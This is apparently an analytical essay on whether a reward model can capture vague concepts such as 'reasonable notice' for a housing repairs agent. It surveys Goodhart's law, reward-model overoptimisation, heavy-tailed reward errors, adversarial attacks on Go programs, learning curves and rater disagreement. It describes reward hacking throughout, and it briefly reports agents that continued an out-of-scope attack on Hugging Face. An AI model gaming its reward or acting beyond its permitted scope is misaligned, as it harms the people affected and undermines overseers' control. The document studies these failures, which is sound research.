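If tenants keep changing in ways that nobody can predict, each mismatch is temporary, but the company will never make a final correction. Whether this counts as a principled limit depends on how long the rule has to hold. The company cannot write a rule today that is sure to be right in twenty years, though it can keep a rule right by checking it every year. The two kinds of limit are therefore enough to describe a target that keeps changing, provided people specify how long the rule must hold.

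Whose judgement should count is a different question, because it remains even when we know exactly how people will change. If a tenant used to mind strangers entering her flat while she was at work, and no longer does after two years with the agent, we could have complete records of both attitudes and still not know which one the agent should respect.

The company can at least find out how much of the change it caused. It could record what tenants think before it starts using the agent, and have housing staff keep booking visits by hand in one block. If tenants in that block also begin to ask for 30 hours' notice, something other than the agent has probably changed their minds.

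## Does breakdown under optimisation show that the meaning was not captured?

Suppose the reward model trained on the housing staff's choices agrees with them on about 95 of every 100 pairs of notices. The company could test it harder by having a language model write ten thousand notices about the same boiler repair, taking the few with the highest scores, and asking staff and tenants whether these are what they mean by a good notice. If the highest-scoring notice is a page of warm apologies with no date, the reward model has learned something other than what the staff meant.

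Nate Soares had a standard like this in mind when he objected that the hard part of specifying values is finding something that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can. The test applies *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a system searches for outputs that score well on a proxy. The test is worth running, but a failure doesn't prove that nobody can formalise the meaning, nor does a pass prove that somebody has.

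### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause such collapses and often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary error. If a score is true quality plus some noise, the top notice out of ten thousand is probably good, but it probably also got lucky. When quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected quality is

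expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

with score and quality both measured from their averages. If the two variances are equal, a notice that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because one can correct for the noise statistically. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both are right in a way. The company can discount every score by half and stop being disappointed, but if the same discount applies to every notice, the same notice still wins.

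*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the search reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy worked. Suppose the staff compared drafts of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one, because it told the tenant more. A model that learned "longer is better" would fit their choices well, but a search for high scores would produce a 3,000-word notice.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it a good sign. For example, notices that name a two-hour slot might correlate with successful visits because only the well-organised plumbers offer slots. If the agent starts adding slots to every notice, the disorganised plumbers will still turn up late.

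In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone else influences the proxy to serve their own goal. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. Tenants who mention a cough because they have heard that the agent prioritises coughs do something similar.

Only some of these mechanisms involve meaning. The model that rewards 3,000-word notices is wrong about what the staff want. But the agent that invents time slots may represent a successful visit accurately and still be wrong about what causes one, and a tenant's exaggerated cough is no evidence either way about whether anyone can define "emergency". So we need to know which mechanism caused a breakdown before drawing conclusions from it.

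### Measuring the breakdown

Researchers had often seen over-optimised proxies go wrong, but measuring the effect properly would have required an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured how the true score changed.

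One of their methods was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far this moves the answers from what the model would ordinarily write, they used a standard quantity called the *KL divergence*, which for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the true score followed

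R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, this gives:

| Drafts to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

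A company with this proxy should use it to choose from about 150 drafts. If the company chose from 24 million, the selected draft would be no better for tenants than one picked at random, although the proxy score would probably have kept rising.

Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after looking at searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. They found a slightly different curve for reinforcement learning, where training changes the model itself. As they point out, simple regressional noise could never make the true score fall, so the fall must have had another cause, which they think was mainly extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies held up better under optimisation. Their models date from 2022, so the exact numbers matter less now than the shape of the curve.

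Because the judge is a model, the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they intend. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball.

But the same design makes the experiment more informative about limits. The small models were trained to approximate a neural network with 6 billion fixed weights. The "meaning" they had to capture was completely definite, since anyone with a copy of the weights could have computed the true score of any answer. The proxies broke down anyway, so breakdown under optimisation can't be a reliable sign that the target has no formal version.

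### Rare but enormous errors

How badly a proxy fails depends on its largest errors, which a test of average agreement will probably miss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further is useless, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they grow.

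When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalise the language model for moving too far, in KL divergence, from its earlier behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this safeguard can fail completely if the reward model's error has a *heavy tail*, which means that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx).

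Suppose, for example, that the chance of a draft scoring above t purely by error is 1/t², so a score of a million turns up once in a trillion drafts. An agent could write ordinary notices 9,999 times out of 10,000 and one of these rare notices the other time. Its average score would rise by about 100, while its KL divergence from its old behaviour would be only about 0.002. The tenants' notices would be no better than before. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a score of a million would be so improbable that the same strategy would produce a divergence of about 50 million, and the penalty would easily prevent it.

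Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty can make true quality arbitrarily high, provided quality has no upper limit. The scores from two reward models they examined looked light-tailed, and an automated search for odd strings of text that would score highly found little worth exploiting. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice and warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

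Two models of "reasonable notice" could therefore agree with the staff equally often, yet one could withstand a hard search while the other failed. The difference would lie in how each model errs on very unusual notices. The phrase is the same in both cases, so we would learn nothing about it from this difference. A developer can also change the outcome, for instance by capping the score, without learning anything more about what tenants want.

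### How much do more data and better scorers help?

If a breakdown comes from too little data, more data should postpone it. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured by how much. They repeated the 2022 design with newer models, again using a large reward model, now with 70 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true score, as given by the large model, at any strength of search.

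That peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A curve in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, while a straight line in M fitted badly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), then the 500-fold increase in data across the whole experiment raises it by about 40 per cent. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. This limit is temporary by definition, since more data always moves it, but no housing company will ever collect that many comparisons.

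The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the theory behind the law assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of every other. On that assumption, knowing that tenants prefer draft B to draft A tells us nothing about draft C. But a person who was told why B is better would learn something about many other drafts. The proxies in the experiment worked on prompts that were not in their training data, so they must have generalised too, and a method that generalised better might exceed the law's prediction.

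Developers have also tried to make scorers harder to exploit. They can combine several reward models, so that a notice has to fool all of them, or mark down answers about which the scorer is unsure. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which such methods help. The title of one, by Eisenstein and others, gives a fair summary: ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". (*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.)

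A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of things to check. If one item on the list is whether the notice gives a date, a page of apologies does nothing to satisfy it. But a search can still exploit whatever the list omits, and a notice with a date, a slot and a phone number could also threaten the tenant with eviction. Jan Leike suggests refining a rubric until it becomes hard to cheat, which amounts to repeating the optimisation test and fixing the flaws it reveals. The result may resemble what happened when Zhang and colleagues' agent used Lean's error messages and produced more correct translations, but also more mistranslations that were accepted. A proxy that is visibly failing can still be worth optimising, as long as someone can tell the correct outputs from the incorrect ones.

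### Go as a control case

To test whether breakdown is a sign of an indefinable meaning, we need a control case, in which the concept has an exact definition and a system is very good at applying it. Winning at Go is a suitable concept because the rules settle who has won every finished game, and programs have played better than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, even though it loses to human amateurs. It usually won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a threat KataGo did not detect in time. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per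 move, the attacker won 72 per cent of games. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several top programs.

An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues is a less clean control. When KataGo played with little or no search, the attack induced it to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the literal scoring rules for computer Go. Human players would normally agree to remove the attacker's stranded stones before counting, and KataGo would then have won. So a sceptic could say that in those games the exact rules did not capture what people mean by winning. That objection does not apply to the ring attack, because KataGo really does lose the stones.

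Defending against the ring attack turned out to be surprisingly hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92 per cent of games against it.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power that went into the defender, still won 81 per cent of games at a superhuman level of play.
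- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. Ring attacks beat it too.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a beginner can easily learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs are vulnerable because they train against copies of themselves, which share their blind spots.

Winning at Go has a formal definition, but a neural network's learned estimate of who was winning still failed. The failure persisted through about a year and a half of attempted repairs, so even a stubborn breakdown doesn't show that a limit is principled. If the top-scoring notices are absurd and stay absurd after retraining, the company has learned that this model, trained in this way, has not captured what the staff meant. To show that no model could, someone would still have to give a reason, such as a disagreement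 between tenants that no record can settle.

The comparison with Go removes an argument for a principled limit but does not rule out such a limit. "Respectful" may be nothing like "winning", and a training problem and a principled limit could both be present.

There is a more general reason to expect breakdowns. In 2022 Skalse and others studied proxies that no search could exploit, meaning that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score. Aouad and colleagues report their result as showing that any such proxy, unless trivial, must rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward. So a model that is very good but imperfect will fail somewhere if the search is unrestricted.

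People would fail this test too. The person who approved of the robotic hand was fooled by a camera angle, but nobody thinks she didn't know what grasping is. If being fooled by a case found through a hard enough search meant that a person didn't understand a concept, hardly anyone would understand any concept.

### What a pass shows

A model that has fully captured a meaning should pass the test, provided the judges can see what they are judging. But passing doesn't show that a model has fully captured the meaning, only that this search found no breakdown.

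KataGo also shows that a long search for weaknesses is poor evidence of safety if it looks in the wrong places. Before Wang's team attacked it, KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, each in effect a search for its own weaknesses. That training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. The attack that made KataGo pass too early took about 20 days by the same measure, and it found a weakness that self-play had missed by searching elsewhere. Tseng's defended programs also seemed safe for as long as they faced only the attackers they had trained against.

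The strength of the search also matters. With the numbers in the earlier table, a company that tried up to 150 drafts would see only improvement and might conclude that its proxy was sound. The answer always depends on the judges too. If the managers believe that any notice sent 24 hours ahead is reasonable, they will approve every winning notice that meets the deadline, though a tenant might not.

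Hard searches also tend to produce strange cases that people may not yet have made up their minds about. If the winning notice tells tenants about the visit in a song played through the entry phone, some of them may not know whether it counts as reasonable. In that case the model has made no mistake, because there was no settled meaning for it to match, and somebody has to decide whether the word applies, as with Waismann's gigantic cat.

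### Not knowing and not acting

An agent that sends a bad notice may not know the notice is bad, or may know and send it anyway. The two cases look the same to the tenant but call for different remedies. More examples of good notices would help an agent that doesn't know, but might do nothing for one whose training rewards it for completed bookings. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in his reply to Barnett.

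According to the AI-testing nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of their task but continued. Such a failure is not evidence that the meaning of "in scope" is hard to formalise, because the agents applied the term correctly.

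The company can check for this by showing the bad notice to the same model in a fresh conversation, where nothing depends on the answer, and asking whether it is what the staff would want. If the model answers no and explains why, it probably has the concept and isn't using it. But the question itself may suggest that something is wrong, so the company should also ask about good notices. If the model rejects every notice, its answers aren't evidence that it has the concept.

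### Running the test

A company that wanted to learn as much as possible from an optimisation test could proceed as follows.

1. **Decide what counts as failure before searching.** Großmann warns that if nobody fixes the intention in advance, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards. The company should choose its judges, including tenants, and write down the question they will answer.
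2. **Search at several strengths and in more than one way.** It could take the best of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 drafts, then train an agent against the score, then have someone deliberately try to fool the scorer. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare pressure between methods, so the proxy's own score is probably a better yardstick.
3. **Hide the winners among ordinary notices.** Judges who know that a notice came from a hard search will look for faults in it.
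4. **Run a control with an exact target.** The company could invent a points scheme with thirty precise conditions, have a short program compare notices by it, and train a second reward model on those comparisons, as many as the staff supplied. The program can then say exactly when the second model breaks down. A single condition such as 24 hours' notice would be too easy to make a fair comparison.
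5. **Ask the agent about its own failures**, in the way just described.
6. **Repair the model and search again from scratch.** Old attacks are a poor test of a new defence, as the Go programs showed.

The company can then compare what it finds with this table:

| What happens | Likely explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' ratings rise more slowly than the score but never fall | Ordinary noise | Whether a harder search would make them fall |
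| Ratings fall, and the control breaks down at about the same point | Too little data, or a weak training method | Whether the meaning has a principled limit as well |
| Ratings fall much earlier than in the control | This meaning is harder to learn than the points scheme | Whether it is merely more complicated, or unsettled |
| Judges disagree with each other about the winning notices | There may be no single meaning to match | Whether they would agree if they knew more |
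| The agent reliably identifies its own bad notices | It knows the meaning but doesn't act on it | How to change what it pursues |
| Nobody finds a bad notice | This search found nothing | What another search would find |

A company that reports a pass should also state how high the rate of bad notices could still be. If judges look at 300 winning notices chosen at random and find none bad, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the notices this search produces are bad, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The figure applies to that search, those judges and that version of the model, so the company will have to run the test again if it retrains the agent or lets it write to tenants in a new way.

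## What other evidence could tell a temporary limit from a principled one?

An optimisation test can show that one model has failed to capture "reasonable notice", but the company also wants to know whether a later model could succeed. It can plot how errors fall as examples accumulate, find out why people disagree, compare models that different developers trained, and ask whether anyone can name something that would block every method. A temporary limit and a principled one can produce the same results for years, so a single measurement seldom distinguishes them. The company learns more by changing something, such as the model or the facts provided to it, and measuring again.

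### Does the error level off?

A *learning curve* shows how a model's error changes as it learns from more examples. Researchers often describe it with the formula

E(n) = E∞ + A·n^(−b)

where n is the number of examples, and A and b set how large the removable error is and how fast it shrinks. E∞ is the *floor*, the error that would remain however many examples the model saw. If the only problem is too little data, the floor should be about zero. A principled limit predicts a floor above zero.

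Suppose the repairs agent sorts tenants' messages into emergencies and everything else. It gets about 20 per cent wrong after 100 examples and 9.2 per cent wrong after 10,000. A curve with a floor of 8 per cent fits both results (A = 1.2, b = 0.5), but so does a curve with no floor (A ≈ 0.43, b ≈ 0.17):

| Examples | Error with an 8% floor | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
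| 1,000 | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| 10,000 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 100,000 | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1% | 4.2% |

A third measurement at 1,000 examples would help if the company tests the model on enough messages. With 500 test messages, chance typically moves the measured error by about 1.5 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the gap between the curves. With 5,000, the figure is about half a point.

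Even then, the company has only compared two formulas. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, recommends allowing for a floor in many problems and holding back some points to test the extrapolation, since people can overfit a learning curve like any other model. Fitting one also takes judgement. For *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020), researchers picked out the points from small training sets by eye and dropped them before fitting a curve with a floor.

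A curve can also look flat long before it reaches its floor. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) studies a very simple learner that gets a kind of case right once it has seen one. If a kind makes up a share p of all messages, the chance that the learner still hasn't met it after n examples is (1 − p)^n. Suppose that 8 per cent of messages are oddities of 800,000 different kinds, each turning up once in ten million messages. After 10,000 examples, the learner still gets nearly all of that 8 per cent wrong, and an engineer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the curve had reached its floor. With more examples, these errors fall to 7.2 per cent of all messages after a million and 2.9 per cent after ten million.

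If the frequency of rare cases falls more gradually, the curve resembles the one with no floor. When the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to k^−(1+α), the theory gives b = α/(1 + α), so b is about 0.17 when α = 0.2. But the company can't infer the cause from the curve. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), three mechanisms produce curves of this shape, including a long tail of rare situations.

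A real floor may still come from the model rather than the concept. An agent that reads only the text of each message can't tell whether a tenant with a broken boiler is healthy or frail, however many messages it sees, but adding the tenant's age and health might lower the floor. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about models that learn one task and then transfer to another. Their fitted floors depended on how much data was available and how far the two tasks differed, as well as on the error built into the second task. Bad labels can also create a floor. If the staff mislabel 8 per cent of the test messages, a perfect model will appear to get 8 per cent wrong.

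So a floor is good evidence of a principled limit only if it stays the same when the company changes the model, the facts it is given and the people who label the tests. Even without a floor, the error can fall too slowly to help. On the curve above, halving the error takes about 60 times as many examples, so a company that receives 3,000 messages a year would need about two centuries to get from 10,000 examples to 600,000.

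### Why do people disagree?

Disagreement among the people who supply the answers sets a minimum error rate, which the company can calculate before it trains a model. Suppose tenants agree on four visits in five and split 60 to 40 over the rest. A model that sees only the visit and gives one verdict on it can at best match the majority, so it will contradict at least 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.4) of the tenants' answers, however it was built. If the learning curve flattens at an error rate of about 8 per cent, disagreement is probably the reason.

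People disagree because some make careless mistakes, some lack a relevant fact, and some have a lasting difference of opinion. More care or more information would resolve the first two kinds of disagreement, so only the third suggests a principled limit.

The company can detect carelessness by asking the same people the same question twice. Suppose 100 tenants split evenly over whether six visits in a month are respectful, and the company asks them again a month later. If they were answering roughly at random, about 50 will change their answer. If each has a settled view and slips one time in twenty, only about 10 will. The company should wait long enough before asking again that people don't just repeat the answer they remember giving.

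Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested for noise differently, by looking for clusters of answers. They showed people pairs of sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 answers each. For each pair, they set aside ten answers and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to the rest. If the disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the single curve should predict the ten answers set aside as well as the mixture does.

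For most pairs, the answers formed one main cluster. For 20 per cent, however, there was a substantial second cluster, and models that allowed for more than one cluster generally predicted the hidden answers better. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. The average of such answers may not match the view of either group.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also checked whether people had disagreed for lack of context. They collected judgements about single words, whole sentences, and sentences with a full paragraph of background. Disagreement rose with context, and the variance of the answers went from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For instance, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but they diverged after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Longer texts are more tiring, which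 could explain some of the extra variance. But tiredness doesn't explain well why the answers formed separate clusters, which were also more pronounced for sentences and paragraphs than for single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part of the study exploratory, but it suggests that the company shouldn't assume more background will lead tenants to agree, especially if it adds things to disagree about.

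The raters in this study did not answer the same question twice or discuss their answers, so a stable cluster could still be a shared mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes such a case. A sentence like "she began the book" leaves out what she began doing, which is usually reading but might be writing. People disagreed about what followed from such sentences, although typically only one answer was correct. The researchers think some people had trouble imagining a different scenario.

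Later studies have tried to separate mistakes from real differences. In 2020 Yixin Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items of a similar kind. The models of the time were almost perfect where people agreed and barely better than guessing where they did not, so an average error rate combined two different situations. In 2024 Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected 1,933 explanations from annotators for their labels on 500 sentence pairs. The annotators later judged whether those explanations, including their own, were valid. A label was probably a mistake if the annotator rejected her own earlier reason for it, but the difference may be real if she stood by that reason while others objected.

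The company could borrow this method and add a discussion. It would collect tenants' answers and reasons privately, let the tenants discuss them, and ask again privately a few weeks later. If their answers converge, some tenants may have learned something, or they may just have been reluctant to contradict a landlord who was in the room. If they know the same facts, have heard each other's reasons and still disagree, the disagreement will probably last, at least among these tenants.

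### Do separately trained models converge?

If a concept reflects a real pattern in the world, different learners should tend to find it. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the researcher John Wentworth proposes that this holds for most human concepts. He suggests that a concept summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same summaries. If this is true of "emergency", models should agree about it more as they improve.

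*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose the residents of ten flats report that they have no water because the water main has burst. Once you know the main has burst, one report doesn't help you predict another. You could also work out that the main had burst from any nine of the reports. When a hidden cause meets both conditions, two agents who predict the reports equally well can translate it into each other's terms.

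The result assumes that the agents already make the same predictions. A landlord and a tenant may know when the plumber will come and how everyone will react, and still disagree about whether the visits are respectful. So the theorem offers some hope for "burst main" and perhaps for "emergency", but little for "respectful".

Most of the experiments concern a related idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations of the world grow more alike, even if some learned from pictures and others from text. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, Huh's team found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the picture's caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap was greater for better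 language models.

Several teams have since questioned what this shows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large models can look more alike by chance, partly because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and larger models have more layers to try. They estimated the chance level by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation with a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. They conclude that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart everything is.

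In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the overlap between the vision and language models' neighbours dropped from 13.5 per cent to 0.8. With so many candidates, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, and a language model might match it with another of the same make. The two kinds of model shared broad categories but arranged the details differently.

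Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that these studies conflict largely because their tests differ in strictness. The ten nearest items among 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so some of the drop is expected from a finer test. They also found that correcting for the best pair of layers can remove a trend that appears in comparisons of fixed layers, and they regard overall convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

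These results are only loosely relevant to housing, since most come from comparing pictures with captions. But even the critics find agreement on broad categories, which is mildly encouraging for a coarse distinction like emergency versus routine, and less so for fine judgements about tone and timing.

Models can also agree because they share a design or training text. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity, against 0.612 for trained ones, so their shared design produced much of the similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. Three reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different from each other. This is more consistent with models having learned which words tend to occur together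 than with all of them having found the same deep concepts.

Agreement with people is subject to the same doubt. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models capture much of how people group and compare concepts, with gaps in abstract reasoning and in grounding in the real world. But the models learned from text that people wrote, so if five of them classify six visits a month as respectful, they may be repeating an attitude common online. The company would learn more from models trained on different data, for example one trained on tenants' complaints in one town and another on managers' decisions in a second town.

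Real convergence may not last either. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post, compares it to the way sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes under similar pressures. On this view, models that learn in similar conditions will often share concepts, but a new design or training method could end the agreement.

### When models disagree about a written rule

Disagreement between models can be informative when they are all supposed to follow the same document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used such disagreement to look for faults in written specifications. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants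 a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the ratings measured disagreement. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

Zhang's team then tested whether disagreement among models pointed to problems in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. Three judge models checked the answers of five OpenAI models against it. All five answers broke the specification for 9.7 per cent of the requests that had divided the models most, but for only 0.7 per cent of those on which they mostly agreed. If five models give noticeably different answers and none complies with the specification, there may be no answer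 that does. In one case, refusing a request broke the instruction to assume good intentions, while granting it broke the rules on safety.

Very different answers can also comply with the same specification. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed them all, so the specification gave no basis for preferring the more helpful refusals.

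Hard requests could produce both disagreement and violations even if the document were faultless, so the correlation doesn't prove that the document is to blame. The judges were unreliable as well. On average, two of them agreed about 72 per cent of the time. They flagged about 40 per cent of answers, and judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 52 per cent of the time. *Fleiss' kappa* measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

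(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the judges' disagreements to different readings of the specification, not to oversights. For example, the judges differed over whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution is inaccurate if everything in it is true.

Agreement between the models doesn't prove that a rule is clear, either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang's team thinks the refusals broke the specification's rule that no topic is off limits.

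Many of the faults the study found look temporary, because a writer could fix them by saying which principle takes priority or adding an example. Others may be permanent. The specification tells models to take an objective point of view, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that a truly neutral position always exists, for instance on whether a firm should charge less in poorer countries. The company can check its own rules by rewriting the ones models disagree about and testing them on new cases. If the models then agree and tenants still recognise the rule as the one they wanted, the limit was temporary.

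### Can anyone say what blocks every method?

To show that a limit is principled, one must identify an obstacle that no permitted method could overcome. Repeated failure is not enough, as the history of machine translation shows. But a limit isn't necessarily temporary just because no one has identified such an obstacle. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. For eight years the lack of one looked like unfinished work, until Church and Turing proved that no such procedure could exist.

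A good argument also shows what would help and what would not. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that an assumption about how people choose can separate a person's wants from her mistakes, but more records of her behaviour can't. The tenants' 60–40 split implies that telling the model which tenant it is dealing with might reduce the error, but making the model larger won't remove it. The company can check both predictions.

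Young, whose proof about harm failed because it rested on a misunderstanding of what "external" implies, also conjectures that no finite process of learning can give a complete model of an ambiguous concept. This may well be true, but it would be a permanent limit only if the model had to be perfect. Similarly, no finite number of tosses will reveal a bent coin's exact chance of heads, yet the error shrinks towards zero as the tosses accumulate.

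Young's example from medicine is more persuasive because it identifies a specific gap that more medical data would not fill. A system has to minimise harm and can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Even if it predicts every outcome perfectly, it still needs a way to weigh one great harm against several smaller ones. A hospital could adopt a rule for this, but it would then be deciding what to count as the lesser harm, and some of its doctors might disagree.

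### A diagnostic table

| Evidence | If the limit is temporary | If the limit is principled | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | Error keeps falling, or the floor drops with a better model or more facts | The floor stays put whatever model or permitted facts the company tries | Rare cases, bad labels, too few test cases |
| Disagreement between people | It shrinks when they take more care, learn more or talk | They give the same opposing answers again, knowing the same facts | Shared mistakes, tiredness, pressure to agree |
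| Comparison of models | Models with different teachers converge, or a clearer rule ends their disagreement | They keep dividing over the same cases after honest rewriting | Shared data or design, unreliable judges, a rewrite that changes the rule |
| Stated reason | Nobody can name an obstacle that survives better methods | Someone can, and its predictions hold | Arguments that rule out only perfection or only one method |

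Evidence from the top three rows can make a principled limit more or less likely, but the company needs evidence from the last row to establish one. It also has to apply the table to each part of "reasonable notice" separately.

The 24-hour minimum is easy to formalise because a program can check it by comparing two times, with no errors that more data would need to remove. People and models may disagree about when the 24 hours start, but the company could settle this now by adding one sentence to the rule. Any limit here is therefore temporary.

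The company should expect the error on emergencies to fall as examples accumulate, and to fall further once the agent is told the weather and who lives in each flat. Two managers who disagree about a broken boiler will often agree when they hear that the tenant is eighty. Models from different developers will probably give the same answers about floods, although that alone proves little. Most of this limit therefore looks temporary. The stated reason to expect a small remainder is that nobody can decide in advance about cases nobody has imagined, but that reason applies only if people stop adding to the rules.

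The table gives a different result for whether visits are respectful. A model's error in predicting the tenants' answers will probably level off near the amount expected from their disagreement. Knowing who works nights should lower that floor, so part of the limit is temporary here too. But if the landlord and the tenants know all the facts about the six visits and still give opposite answers a month later, no single verdict can match what both sides mean. The agent can still record that the tenant in flat 7 objects to a fourth visit and that her neighbour doesn't mind.

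## Can a system ask less as its specification improves?

When the repairs company first switches on its agent, the agent has forty past call-outs to learn from, so it should probably ask a manager about most doubtful messages. Each answer settles a booking and gives the agent another labelled example. If the limit is temporary, the agent's estimates improve as the examples accumulate, and it can ask less. This works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong and the managers read what it sends them.

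### What is a question worth?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is trying to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The analysis was meant to establish when such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, but the same calculation shows what the agent gains by asking a manager.

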